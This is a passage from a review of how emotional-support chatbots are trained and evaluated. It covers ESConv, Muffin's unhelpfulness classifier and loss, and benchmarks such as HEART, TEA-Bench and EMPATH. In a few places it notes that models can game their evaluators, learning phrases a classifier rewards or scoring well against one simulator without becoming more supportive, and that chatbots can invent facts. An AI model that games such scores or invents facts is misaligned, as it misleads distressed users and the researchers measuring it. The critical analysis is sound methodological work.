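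Giving each message a single label is also a simplification. In the larger release of 1,300 conversations, 17.7 percent of supporters' turns use two or more strategies, according to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026). Reply B, which offers sympathy and then suggests a film, would be one of these turns.

Unlike most such collections, ESConv records how the help-seekers felt. Their average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale, but much of the drop comes from selection, because Liu and colleagues normally accepted a conversation only if distress had fallen by at least one point. They take the drop as proof that the support worked, but they had no comparison group.

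Help-seekers rated the supporter after every two messages, and only 254 of 6,213 ratings (4 percent) were "bad" or "very bad". A model can learn a lot about decent support from such data but very little about bad support.

Imitation still helped. In 100 test conversations, people preferred the chatbot BlenderBot trained on ESConv over the original by 73 to 20.

### Muffin's three facets

In *Muffin*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out to teach such models what not to write. They took the idea of the unhelpful message from Burleson's work. Jiashuo Wang's doctoral thesis, *Emotionally Intelligent Conversational Agents* (2025), which has a chapter on Muffin, gives an example. A help-seeker's fiancé has left, and they have no one to talk to because their family never liked him. A model called KEMI suggests talking to their parents.

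Wang and colleagues argue that a reply often fails because of a single flaw. Their classifier therefore checks three facets separately and labels a reply unhelpful if it fails any of them.

| Facet | A reply fails if it | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Expresses no concern, understanding or interest | About 3,000 |
| Communication skill | Is MI non-adherent | About 17,000 |
| Coherence | Doesn't fit the conversation | About 12,000 |

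The empathy examples are the Reddit replies that Sharma and colleagues coded. Wang and colleagues thought it too harsh to score advice as unempathic when the help-seeker had asked for it. They used GPT-4 to find explicit and implicit requests for advice, checked by hand whether the advice given was reasonable, and relabeled reasonable advice as empathic. Reply E could therefore pass this facet if the disappointed employee had written "I don't know what to do."

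The skill examples come from Welivita and Pu's *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums* (2022). They hired 12 trained counselors to code single sentences from Reddit and CounselChat, a website where therapists answer questions from the public. In the first round, two counselors chose the same label for only 41 percent of the sentences. After the best coders settled most of the disputes, the reported kappa was .55, which is moderate. On CounselChat, the coders often confused advice given with permission and advice given without it, the distinction Muffin relies on most.

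Of the 16,811 sentences that received a final label, 3,614 were MI non-adherent. Of these, 63 percent were unrequested advice, 25 percent orders, 9 percent confrontation and 3 percent warnings. Muffin's "communication skill" facet therefore mainly detects advice and orders.

Therapists broke the MI rules about as often as Reddit users did, in 21.6 percent of their sentences compared with 21.3 percent. The more likely explanation is that codes designed for counseling sessions are a poor measure of the quality of a written answer to a stranger's question, though the therapists may have given poor support. For example, Welivita and Pu code telling someone not to stop their medication without talking to their doctor as a warning, which counts as non-adherent.

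For coherence, Wang and colleagues labeled about 4,000 replies from ESConv as coherent, then made two bad versions of each. For one, they substituted a reply from another conversation. For the other, they had GPT-4 change important words so that the reply contradicted the original or changed the subject. The classifier learns from these examples to detect replies that don't fit the conversation. The examples don't include replies that stay on the subject but make an unsupported claim about it.

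### How good the classifier is

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters, on the three sets of examples. Its overall accuracy was 90.72 percent, compared with 78.01 percent for GPT-4 without special training. The accuracy for each facet looks less impressive when compared with the score a program could get by always giving the same answer.

| Facet | Trained LLaMA | GPT-4 | Same answer every time |
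|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 83.50% | 69.58% | about 81% |
| Communication skill | 90.43% | 79.01% | about 85% |
| Coherence | 92.98% | 78.76% | about 67% |

The last column is derived from the untrained LLaMA's scores, which are what a program would get if it always gave the same answer. It scored 84.96 percent for skill without flagging anything. For empathy and coherence it kept choosing the rarer answer, so the opposite answer would have scored about 81 and 67 percent. Unlike a program that never flags anything, the trained classifier catches failures, but its accuracy for empathy is less than three points higher.

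The overall figure also doesn't test the rule that one failure is enough to make a reply unhelpful. Each example is labeled for only one facet, so no example shows whether a reply passes all three. The 90.72 percent exactly matches the average of the three accuracies, weighted by the amount of data for each. If the classifier's errors on the three facets were independent, it would get all three right for about 70 percent of replies. Its combined verdict would be right more often than that, because once it correctly identifies one flaw, errors on the other two facets don't change the verdict.

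This calculation also helps resolve a discrepancy in the paper. The three sets add up to about 32,000 examples, but Wang and colleagues give the total as 22,000, and Wang's thesis repeats that figure. The average fits the larger number, so the smaller one is probably a mistake.

Wang and colleagues checked the combined verdict directly on only 200 replies. A human annotator agreed with the classifier on 88 percent of them, and when the two disagreed, the classifier was usually stricter. They don't report agreement corrected for chance.

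Wang and colleagues could have run a more informative test on ESConv by using the classifier to label the human supporters' messages and comparing the labels with the help-seekers' ratings. They don't report such a comparison. If messages labeled as failing didn't get lower ratings, the three facets would be a doubtful guide even to what recipients like.

### The contrastive loss

Muffin starts with a model already trained on ESConv. For each supporter reply in the training conversations, the model writes ten different candidate replies. The classifier gives each candidate a label *l*, which is 1 if it passes all three facets and 0 if it fails any. Training then makes the replies that pass more likely relative to those that fail.

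A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Muffin's contrastive loss compares every candidate *i* with every other candidate *j*:

L = (1 / 2K) × the sum over all i and j ≠ i of max(0, −(lᵢ − lⱼ) × (Pᵢ − Pⱼ + λ))

K is the number of candidates. P is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigns to a reply, so a value closer to zero means a more likely reply. The margin λ, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.01, is the small lead the better reply should have.

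Suppose there are only two candidates for the disappointed employee. Reply C passes and has P = −1.20, while Reply E fails and has P = −1.10. The model slightly prefers E, so the loss should be positive. The formula counts the pair twice, once in each order:

- C first: −(1 − 0) × (−1.20 + 1.10 + 0.01) = 0.09
- E first: −(0 − 1) × (−1.10 + 1.20 + 0.01) = 0.11

The sum is 0.20, and dividing it by 2K = 4 gives a loss of 0.05. Training reduces the loss by making C more likely or E less likely, and the loss reaches zero when C leads by 0.01.

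The two orders should give the same result because they describe the same pair. The results differ because the printed formula adds the margin before multiplying by the difference in labels, so the margin works in the wrong direction when C comes first. A standard margin loss would give 0.11 both times and a total of 0.055. The margin is so small that this hardly matters. The formula appears unchanged in Wang's thesis.

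More importantly, a pair of replies with the same label adds nothing to the loss. The model therefore can't learn from this loss that C is better than a dull reply that also passes, or that an insult is worse than an unrequested tip. If all ten candidates pass, the loss is zero, however mediocre they are.

Muffin adds this contrastive loss, with equal weight, to the ordinary loss, which rewards the model for imitating the human supporter's reply. The two can conflict. When a supporter in ESConv made an unsolicited suggestion, the ordinary loss makes that suggestion more likely, while the contrastive loss discourages similar ones among the candidates.

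### Small gains on its own test

Wang and colleagues applied Muffin to five models and used the classifier to measure how many of the models' replies passed. The first two are versions of BlenderBot trained on ESConv. "Joint" also predicts a support strategy before it writes a reply.

| Model | Passed before | Passed after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 64.83% | 71.26% | 6.43 |
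| BlenderBot-Joint | 61.48% | 64.76% | 3.28 |
| TransESC | 63.24% | 66.02% | 2.78 |
| KEMI | 70.90% | 72.33% | 1.43 |
| MultiESC | 70.00% | 72.38% | 2.38 |

After this training, more than a quarter of each model's replies still failed. The gains are smaller than the classifier's error rate of about 9 percent. They were also measured by the same classifier that supplied the training labels, so a model could raise its score by learning phrases that the classifier rates highly, without becoming more supportive.

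When each model wrote ten replies instead of one, the share that passed hardly changed for three of the five models. MultiESC's share went from 60.83 to 60.87 percent. Wang and colleagues explain that the loss mainly changes which reply ranks first and doesn't remove the unhelpful ones. This may be enough for a chatbot that sends only its most likely reply, but the unhelpful replies are still nearly as likely.

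They also use the word "helpful" generously for replies that pass, defining it to include replies that merely do no harm. For example, asking whether the person ate five portions of fruit and vegetables this week passes the skill facet. They acknowledge the related problem that the classifier accepts BlenderBot's frequent claims to have "experienced something similar", although a conversation full of such remarks may not be supportive.

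One pair of replies shows how arbitrary the classifier's labels can be. A help-seeker whose girlfriend has left him says that he was a burden to her and will be one to any other woman. KEMI's reply praises his attitude, calls him strong and says he'll find someone better. The Muffin version calls him a very good person and says he'll find someone much better. The classifier labels KEMI's reply MI non-adherent and the Muffin version MI adherent, though neither responds to his belief that he is a burden and both promise something the supporter can't know.

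Human judges provide more independent evidence. Four people compared 100 pairs of replies for each of three models while imagining themselves as the help-seeker. According to the thesis, they were PhD students with some knowledge of mental health support. Their verdicts on general helpfulness were as follows:

| Model | Muffin better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-Joint | 41% | 46% | 13% |
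| MultiESC | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| KEMI | 24% | 64% | 12% |

The judges favored Muffin each time, so the training seems to have improved more than the classifier's scores. But about half or more of the comparisons were ties, and a simple sign test on these counts gives a clear result only for BlenderBot-Joint (p is about .09 for MultiESC and .07 for KEMI). Agreement across all the questions was only fair, with a kappa of .39. The judges were also onlookers, so their ratings don't show whether the replies would relieve a person's distress.

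Wang and colleagues also used the classifier with GPT-3.5, without training the model. Whenever a reply failed, they told the model which facet was at fault and asked it to revise. After up to two revisions, the share of replies that passed rose from 75.57 to 93.65 percent. In 50 cases where the revised reply differed from the original, human judges preferred the revision 62 percent of the time and the original 8 percent, the strongest human preference in the paper. Any current language model could follow this kind of feedback. GPT-3.5's original replies passed the skill facet 84.02 percent of the time, less often than those of any of the five smaller models, perhaps because GPT-3.5 gives more advice.

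### What each facet contributed

To find out whether all three facets were necessary, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They trained BlenderBot-Joint with labels from one facet at a time, then compared the wording of its replies with the human supporter's replies in ESConv. BLEU-2 counts shared words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L is based on shared words that appear in the same order.

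| Training labels | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.54 | 17.72 |
| Empathy only | 8.06 | 18.46 |
| Skill only | 7.51 | 17.98 |
| Coherence only | 8.10 | 18.24 |
| All three | 8.38 | 18.35 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model needs all three facets and that each one alone improves on the original. The need for all three holds on BLEU-2 but not on ROUGE-L, where empathy alone scored slightly higher than the full system. The skill labels are an exception to the claim that each facet helps alone, because adding only them slightly lowered BLEU-2.

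They attribute the weak result to the skill facet having the lowest pass rate. But in their own figures it has the highest, with BlenderBot-Joint passing the skill facet 88.93 percent of the time, compared with 80.61 percent for empathy and 80.65 percent for coherence. They may have meant that skill had the lowest failure rate, which would make sense because the loss needs replies that fail, and a facet with few failures gives the model little to learn from. The thesis repeats the original statement.

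A second possible explanation is that the skill labels teach the model to avoid unrequested advice, which the human supporters in ESConv often gave. The model's replies would then resemble theirs less, and a lower score for similar wording would be a sign that the training worked. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure whether people found the replies more helpful.

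### The six replies under Muffin's rule

The table shows how the classifier would probably judge the six replies to the disappointed employee if it applied its instructions consistently.

| Reply | Empathy | MI rules | Coherence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dismissal) | Doubtful | Fail | Pass | Unhelpful |
| B (sympathy and distraction) | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Could go either way |
| C (names the hurt, invites more) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not unhelpful |
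| D (blame) | Doubtful | Probably fail | Pass | Probably unhelpful |
| E (action plan) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Unhelpful |
| F (takes a side) | Doubtful | Pass | Probably pass | May pass |

The verdicts on A, C and E are reasonable for this message. The verdict on B depends on whether the classifier labels "Let's find you a good film" as an unrequested suggestion. If it does, B gets the same verdict as A, although most people would much rather receive B.

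F has a good chance of passing. It breaks none of the MI rules, and the classifier's instructions put opinions in the neutral MI category. F is about the right manager and the right job, so it doesn't resemble the incoherent replies in the training data. It could fail only on the empathy facet, and it would pass there too on a lenient reading.

Naming a feeling removes even that obstacle. The reply "You must feel so betrayed. Your manager is corrupt and used you" should pass all three facets. Muffin would then train a model to prefer this accusation to Reply E's sensible plan. None of the facets covers endorsement, so the system can't penalize a reply for agreeing too much.

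The rule can be too strict about replies that warn of danger, because a single failed facet decides the verdict, however valuable the warning is. Wang and colleagues give an example of poor communication skill in which a help-seeker says they feel worthless and have never contemplated suicide. The supporter tells them to watch out anyway, because this can be a sign of worsening depression. The remark could be kinder, but a person in that position may need to hear it.

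Wang and colleagues accept that their labels cover only replies that most help-seekers would find unhelpful, and that some replies harm particular people in particular circumstances. They see personalization as the remedy, although it would require collecting sensitive data. The labels also come from codes designed for other purposes, which is a simpler cause of some of the errors above.

### What later systems kept

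In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also trained on bad replies but did not use the MI codes. They started from 196 failed conversations that the ESConv team had filtered out and released separately. From these and the output of newer models, they identified five common errors: a strategy that doesn't suit the moment, lack of empathy, an emotional shift that comes too early, a template response and a misread emotion. Three psychologists labeled examples, which a language model used as a guide to label the rest.

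Muffin gives a reply the same label whether it offers advice at the wrong moment or phrases good advice badly. Zhang and colleagues also separated these two types of error, training one model to choose a strategy and another to write the reply, and using each type of error to train the model responsible for it. Both models learned through direct preference optimization, which, like Muffin's loss, uses pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.

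The pairs for the writing model included 4,371 replies that lacked empathy, 3,916 template responses and 3,600 early emotional shifts. Including template responses is useful because Muffin doesn't penalize formulaic replies that pass its checks. But the preferred reply in each pair was the human one from ESConv. These replies averaged 125 characters, compared with 84 for the rejected ones, so the model may have partly learned to write longer replies. The list of errors doesn't include taking sides, so this system could also fail to penalize Reply F.

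Other systems stopped using labels for unhelpfulness. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) trains models on pairs of better and worse strategies. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward a model for its reasoning about the person's situation and emotions as well as for its final reply. They warn that rewards in this field are unreliable and that training on them can make replies more repetitive.

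Advice is again viewed somewhat more favorably. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) reports that its model improved particularly at making suggestions and sharing experiences, and counts both as successes. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) keeps ESConv's eight strategies but tells the model to make suggestions "without overstepping or telling them what to do", which is close to the MI rule about permission.

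Some researchers now train or test models on how the help-seeker seems to feel. *RLVER* (2025) uses a simulated user whose emotions supply the reward. In one of its sample conversations, the user's colleagues have rejected an idea, and the chatbot offers to "grab a bite later" and to go over a written version that night. The simulated user ends up "feeling way better". A real user might not be comforted by the offer of a meal, since a chatbot can't keep it. This reward is closer to a measure of change in distress than Muffin's labels are, but it is based on a simulated user's distress rather than a person's.

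A graded scale can also separate useless replies from harmful ones, which Muffin's label combines. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) scores the change in a user's mood from 1 to 5. A reply that triggers or worsens negative emotions gets 1, and one that feels perfunctory and leaves the user in the same state gets 2.

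## Benchmarks, rubrics and judges for current chatbots

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems on equal terms. Current chatbots get close to full marks on tests that measure only whether a reply is comforting, so newer benchmarks have harder tasks. The 2026 benchmarks differ in what they score (one reply or a whole conversation), who plays the help-seeker, and who judges the replies.

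### HEART: choosing the better next reply

*HEART* (2026) gives people and language models the same task of writing the next message to someone in distress. The researchers took 280 conversation histories from ESConv, each ending where the help-seeker reveals distress or conflict or asks for help. They added 20 "adversarial" histories, in which a language model rewrote the help-seeker's messages to make them hostile. For each history, 16 language models and three people from a pool of 12 each wrote a reply of one to three sentences.

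Judges then compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. The human judges had no rubric and chose the reply that seemed more natural and empathic. The LLM judges also scored five dimensions:

| Dimension | What a good reply does | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|
| Human alignment | Sounds like something a thoughtful person would say | None in particular |
| Empathic responsiveness | Acknowledges and validates feelings without minimizing them | Person-centeredness |
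| Attunement | Picks up the details and emotional signals of this conversation | Interpretations, in Sharma and colleagues' code |
| Resonance | Moves things forward with a question or a concrete next step | Explorations, but also advice |
| Task-following | Keeps to a supporter's role and the help-seeker's goals | Respect for autonomy in motivational interviewing |

Human judges comparing a model's reply with a person's preferred the model's in 46.8 percent of cases and the person's in 35.8 percent. The rest were ties, although the published instructions told judges to pick a winner. LLM judges preferred the model's reply more often, in 53.3 percent of cases.

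The researchers converted these results into chess-style ratings. GPT-5 came first with 1612, Polaris 4.0 came second with 1604, and the best human replies scored 1510. The ratings seem to compress the differences, since by the published formula GPT-5 should beat an average entry about 66 percent of the time, but it won 86 percent of its comparisons. Polaris is made by Hippocratic AI, where some of the researchers work, and the paper praises its speed for several paragraphs.

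The original ESConv replies came last, with a score of 1343, below even the older Llama models. Muffin and DecoupledESC were both trained on these replies, so a chatbot that imitated them perfectly would have done badly here. The comparison is a little unfair to the ESConv supporters, who were chatting live, while the new writers could polish a single message.

On the adversarial histories, the leading models only matched the human writers. The human writers more often named the tension or set a limit, while the models kept offering reassurance. This result is tentative because it rests on only 20 histories.

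None of the five dimensions covers endorsement. Reply F ("Your manager is corrupt and used you") refers to the employee's situation and doesn't minimize the hurt, so it could score well on attunement and empathic responsiveness, though a strict judge might mark it down under task-following. The format also misses much of Reply C's value because nobody answers its question. The researchers describe the scores as measuring perceived empathy, meaning how empathic a reply sounds to a judge, and distinguish this from how supported a person feels afterwards.

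### TEA-Bench: advice that has to be true

HEART doesn't check whether a reply is accurate. If the disappointed employee wants somewhere quiet to walk after work, a chatbot may warmly recommend a park that doesn't exist. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots give better support when they can look things up. The paper calls the guidance it measures "instrumental support", but most of that guidance is informational support.

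The benchmark has 81 scenarios and 31 tools, including maps, weather, news and a way to find the user's time and location. A language model plays the help-seeker for up to 15 turns. A second program checks whether the chatbot's factual claims come from the user's words or from a tool. An LLM judge scores the whole conversation from 0 to 4 on diversity, fluency, human-likeness, information and effectiveness. The benchmark averages the scores and converts them to a scale of 0 to 100.

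Some simulated users are "action-oriented" and cope by doing something. Others are "emotion-oriented" and want validation before they accept any suggestion. The table gives results for four of the nine models, without tools and then with them.

| Model | Score, action-oriented users | Score, emotion-oriented users | Factual replies with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 → 87.8 | 70.6 → 74.4 | 25% → 18% |
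| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5 → 84.1 | 59.9 → 71.0 | 65% → 21% |
| Qwen-plus | 72.5 → 84.9 | 72.9 → 71.2 | 69% → 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 → 82.0 | 73.5 → 70.7 | 22% → 12% |

With tools, all nine models made fewer unsupported claims and scored higher with action-oriented users. Sui and colleagues write that most models also improved with emotion-oriented users, but in their figures five of the nine got slightly worse. This pattern fits research on unrequested advice, which finds that better information does little for someone who first wants to be heard.

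It is partly built into the simulation, though, because the emotion-oriented users are instructed to resist early suggestions. Simulated users also express doubt whenever the checking program finds an unsupported claim, so a chatbot that invents less will automatically meet less resistance.

The scoring favors advice. A conversation without any suggestions gets 1 point out of 4 for information, and the top mark requires many suggestions, all of them effective. The effectiveness score depends on whether the simulated user embraces the suggestions. Reply E would therefore earn points that Reply C couldn't. In the Lend an Ear experiment, however, Kumar and colleagues subtracted points for unrequested advice. Training a chatbot on both scores would both reward and penalize such advice.

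Endorsement is missing here too. Nothing the employee wrote supports the claim that the manager is corrupt. But the checking program looks for facts such as places, times and events, so it could easily miss an unsupported judgment of someone's character.

### Four models and seven simulated caregivers

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested how models respond to a person in shock. GPT-4.1 played seven people who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia and who had nobody to support them. Each had a set personality, including coping style, resilience and a tendency toward reactance.

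To check whether the simulated caregivers showed their assigned personalities, the researchers had four language models estimate those personalities from the conversations alone. The estimates correlated at .78 with the intended levels, compared with .41 when the instructions left out the personality. The caregivers evidently showed the intended traits, though this doesn't establish that real people with those traits would talk the same way.

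Four models then advised each caregiver for up to ten turns, and GPT-5.4 scored the 28 conversations.

| Adviser | Words written per word from the caregiver | Words per turn | Early problem-solving, times per conversation | Crisis skills (0 to 36) | Change in negative feelings (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.79 | 276 | 0.7 | 28.3 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.84 | 313 | 1.0 | 22.9 | −1.01 |
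| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.88 | 354 | 0.7 | 31.1 | −0.23 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.26 | 587 | 4.3 | 19.6 | −0.51 |

These measures are mainly about timing. Crisis counselors listen and steady the person before they try to solve anything, and counselors who use motivational interviewing (MI) call the urge to fix things too soon the "righting reflex". Acute stress also narrows attention, so 300 words may be more than the caregiver can take in. All four models wrote more text than they received and sometimes offered solutions before exploring the situation.

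However, the word ratio is a crude measure. Reply C has 26 words and answers a message of 22, a ratio of 1.18, so it "talks more than it listens". Reply A has an excellent ratio of 0.27. The ratio is useful for spotting essays, but less so for judging replies to short messages. Dividing the adviser's average word count by the ratio suggests that the simulated caregivers were also wordy, at roughly 150 to 190 words a turn. Someone who has just had terrible news would probably type much less, and a model that still answered with 300 words would score far worse.

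Fonseca and colleagues list seven faults, including false reassurance, claiming understanding without showing it, and moving on too quickly from an emotion. They don't list taking the person's side about who is to blame.

The last two columns don't support the idea that good conduct predicts relief. Claude had the best crisis skills but the smallest fall in negative feelings, smaller even than that of Mistral, which had the worst skills. With only seven caregivers, the differences in feelings between advisers could easily be chance, and the caregiver's identity accounted for about half of the variation. The feelings were also GPT-5.4's guesses, based on the caregiver's first two and last two messages. Fonseca and colleagues warn that a simulated caregiver may just echo the adviser's tone.

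### How far the judges agree

Most of these scores come from language models, so it matters how closely the models' ratings match people's. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how experts, crowd workers (untrained people paid to rate text online) and language models rated 200 conversations on 21 questions. The questions come from four rating schemes, including the one by Sharma and colleagues.

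*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) is a benchmark in which one language model plays users in distress and another scores the chatbot on 19 measures, from crisis detection to sycophancy. In a small comparison with clinicians, two psychologists and an LLM judge chose between pairs of conversations.

| Source | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2025 | Experts with one another | median κ = .58 |
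| | LLM with experts | median κ = .60 |
| | Crowd workers with experts | median κ = .33 |
| *HEART* | People with one another | 79.5% |
| | LLMs with people | 78.7% |
| | LLMs with one another | 85.9% |
| Sui and colleagues | LLM with people, overall score | r = .76 |
| Chacón Sartori | Psychologists with each other | 47% |
| | LLM with each psychologist | 76% and 60% |

Agreement of 78.7 percent gives a chance-corrected kappa of only about .57 if judges pick each of the two replies half the time. On HEART's ambiguous pairs, where people also disagreed, agreement fell to 61.3 percent, a kappa of about .23.

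LLM judges seem to match experts and do better than crowd workers. Part of that match comes from the method, as in Chi and colleagues' study, because Kumar's team compared the LLM with the median of three experts but compared the experts with each other. The paper's discussion gives an even lower figure for crowd workers, .20.

The LLM did best on features that are easy to see in the text. Its agreement with experts was .86 for encouraging someone to say more and .66 for giving advice. For dismissing emotions it was .17, compared with .35 to .51 between pairs of experts. The experts saw dismissal in "Yea, we all wish things were different", while one crowd worker took it for validation. Agreement scores are often low when a fault is rare, but these are still a reason for caution when a benchmark reports that chatbots almost never dismiss feelings.

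In HEART, LLM judges agreed with each other more often than with people, so three of them give fewer than three independent opinions. When they disagreed with people, they tended to prefer warm replies that would suit any conversation.

The choice of rubric can affect results as much as the choice of judge. Chacón Sartori had one LLM judge score the same 57 conversations twice, first on a general scale of 1 to 10 and then with five yes-or-no questions per measure. The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 in first place. A second LLM judge from another company had come within a point of the first on 93 percent of the general-scale scores, so close agreement between judges does not show that a ranking would hold under another reasonable rubric.

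Trained people are not a reliable standard either. Muffin's judges reached only fair agreement, and the two trainees in Chi and colleagues' study had trouble agreeing on endorsement.

For six of the questions, Kumar's team also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. These ratings agreed weakly with those of crowd workers (median κ = .33) and hardly at all with those of experts (.11). The researchers suspect that recipients and crowd workers both rated generously, which would make their ratings look alike. Even so, an LLM judge that closely matches experts may disagree with recipients as much as the experts do.

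Recipients can also miss differences in empathy. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change (2026)* tested exercise-coaching chatbots with three levels of empathy and concludes that users struggled to tell the levels apart but still benefited from more empathy.

### Why agreement is not relief

Agreement between judges shows that they read a reply the same way, but it doesn't show how the person felt afterwards. In Batenburg and Das's experiment, a judge that perfectly reproduced the participants' ratings would have rated the sympathetic and reappraisal replies equally, although only the reappraisal replies reduced distress.

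Statisticians express the relationship as an upper limit:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the score × reliability of the distress measure)

If the reliabilities are .90 and .80, the score's correlation with distress can be as high as .85, though it can also be zero. Improving a judge's reliability raises this limit but doesn't make the rubric more relevant to relief.

In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether distress falls after particular kinds of reply. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to label the strategy in each supporter message in ESConv and to estimate the help-seeker's distress before and after it. Strategy explained only 1.9 percent of the variation in how distress changed from one message to the next.

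Suggestions preceded a fall in distress 48 percent of the time, affirmation 45 percent and questions 30 percent. But ESConv supporters learned to ask questions early and make suggestions late, when many help-seekers were already feeling better. People also tend to thank others for advice, and the labeling scheme counts gratitude as low distress. The figures are therefore weak evidence for Reply E or against the question in Reply C. They do show that the type of reply alone is a poor guide to what happens next.

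### Single replies, whole conversations and simulated people

Judging one reply at a time takes little work and puts every system in the same situation, but some failures appear only later in a conversation. In one of Chacón Sartori's conversations, a simulated older man mentions that his father beat him as a child, then changes the subject to the cost of his medication. Several turns later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gently brings the beatings up again. A judge who saw only that message might well consider it attuned to the man, not knowing that he had changed the subject.

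Results from longer conversations also vary more between runs. Chacón Sartori ran the same tests five times, and Claude Opus 4.7's score for offering crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for crisis detection in the first run and averaged 9.4 over the next five. If a benchmark runs each conversation only once, its scores may be due to chance.

Whole conversations also let researchers see whether a chatbot adjusts its support. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation (2026)* found that as estimated distress rose, a Llama model taught less, by 27.5 percentage points, and validated more, by 31 points. A second model, OLMo, validated at about the same rate at every level of distress. The study doesn't show that the Llama pattern helps anyone, though most researchers in this field would approve of it.

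Nearly all these longer tests use simulated help-seekers, because researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to dozens of experimental chatbots. To see whether such conversations resemble real ones, Gong and colleagues compared ESConv with eight synthetic collections and two partly real ones. Some synthetic conversations ended much like real ones, with the help-seeker feeling better. But one collection had too many positive endings, 88 percent compared with 67 percent in ESConv.

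The synthetic conversations differed from ESConv more in how they reached their endings. In ESConv, the supporter's emotional tone slightly improved predictions of the help-seeker's next state, even after the researchers controlled for the current state and the stage of the conversation. This link was significantly weaker in all eight synthetic collections, where simulated help-seekers often recover at a set pace, largely regardless of what the supporter says.

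More detailed instructions moved the timing of recovery closer to ESConv's but barely changed how strongly help-seekers reacted to individual messages. Three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the same difficulty.

This weakens any benchmark that treats a simulated person's mood as the outcome. If the simulated person barely reacts to the supporter, good and bad supporters will get similar results, which may partly explain why Fonseca and colleagues found no clear difference in feelings. ESConv is also an imperfect standard because Liu and colleagues normally kept only conversations in which distress had fallen. Real conversations probably end badly more often than simulated ones or those in ESConv.

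*EIBench (2026)* covers comforting as well as other situations, including ones where the chatbot must repair its own mistakes. It uses the same simulator to train and test chatbots, so, as with Muffin's classifier, a chatbot may learn only how to get high scores from that simulator.

### Languages, cultures and families

HEART uses English conversations and largely Western ideas of good support, as its researchers acknowledge. EMPATH has a Mexican Spanish half and an American English half, but Chacón Sartori reports results only for the Spanish one. Its scoring rules list indirect local expressions of despair, such as "ya no le veo sentido" ("I don't see the point anymore"), and require Mexican crisis lines. One of the psychologists also objected to slang in a chatbot's replies, a fault that an English-language rubric might not include.

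Translating a rubric is easier than checking that it suits another culture. *I Understand How You Feel (2026)* tests emotional validation in several languages, using an LLM judge that checks for acknowledged feelings, accurate reflection, respect, warmth and safety. The criteria draw on clinical guidelines, including the basic listening skills of motivational interviewing. If people in some culture prefer tactful distraction to having their feelings named, the judge would mark down the replies they like.

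*RESCUE-BENCH (2026)* extends testing to couples and families, where validating one person can mean doubting another. Its LLM judge gave the same score as people in 159 of 200 cases. This agreement is high, but the judge compared a model's answers about emotions and viewpoints with an answer key, which is easier than deciding what would comfort a quarreling couple.

### Studies that measure people's distress

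A few recent studies collect ratings from the users themselves. *StageWell (2026)*, a project on Chinese support conversations, includes a pilot in which 28 secondary-school students rated their state before and after one chatbot session. The average rose from 3.24 to 3.48 on what appears to be a five-point scale. The pilot had no comparison group, and the researchers claim only that the system is usable.

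*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress (2026)* combines people's own stress ratings with automatic scores of their messages. Three programs all scored the messages as more positive and less stressed as the conversation went on. Comparing each person's scores with their own ratings would show whether software can track relief from text. However, people also tend to sound more cheerful when saying goodbye, which could improve the later scores even if their stress hasn't eased.

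*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup? (2026)* has the strongest design of these studies. People recovering from a breakup had one session with a chatbot that helped them reconsider painful beliefs, while a control group only filled in surveys. The study reports a lasting reduction in distress, with a follow-up after seven days. Of those who talked to the chatbot, 62 percent reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19 percent of the control group. They also rated its empathy and support higher, at 6.26 against 4.78.

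This supports the idea that reappraisal can bring relief. But the chatbot group got a conversation, attention and a new way of thinking all at once, so the comparison can't show which replies helped. The trial also tested only one chatbot. To find out whether HEART's ratings predict relief, researchers would need to run the same kind of trial with several chatbots that HEART ranks far apart.
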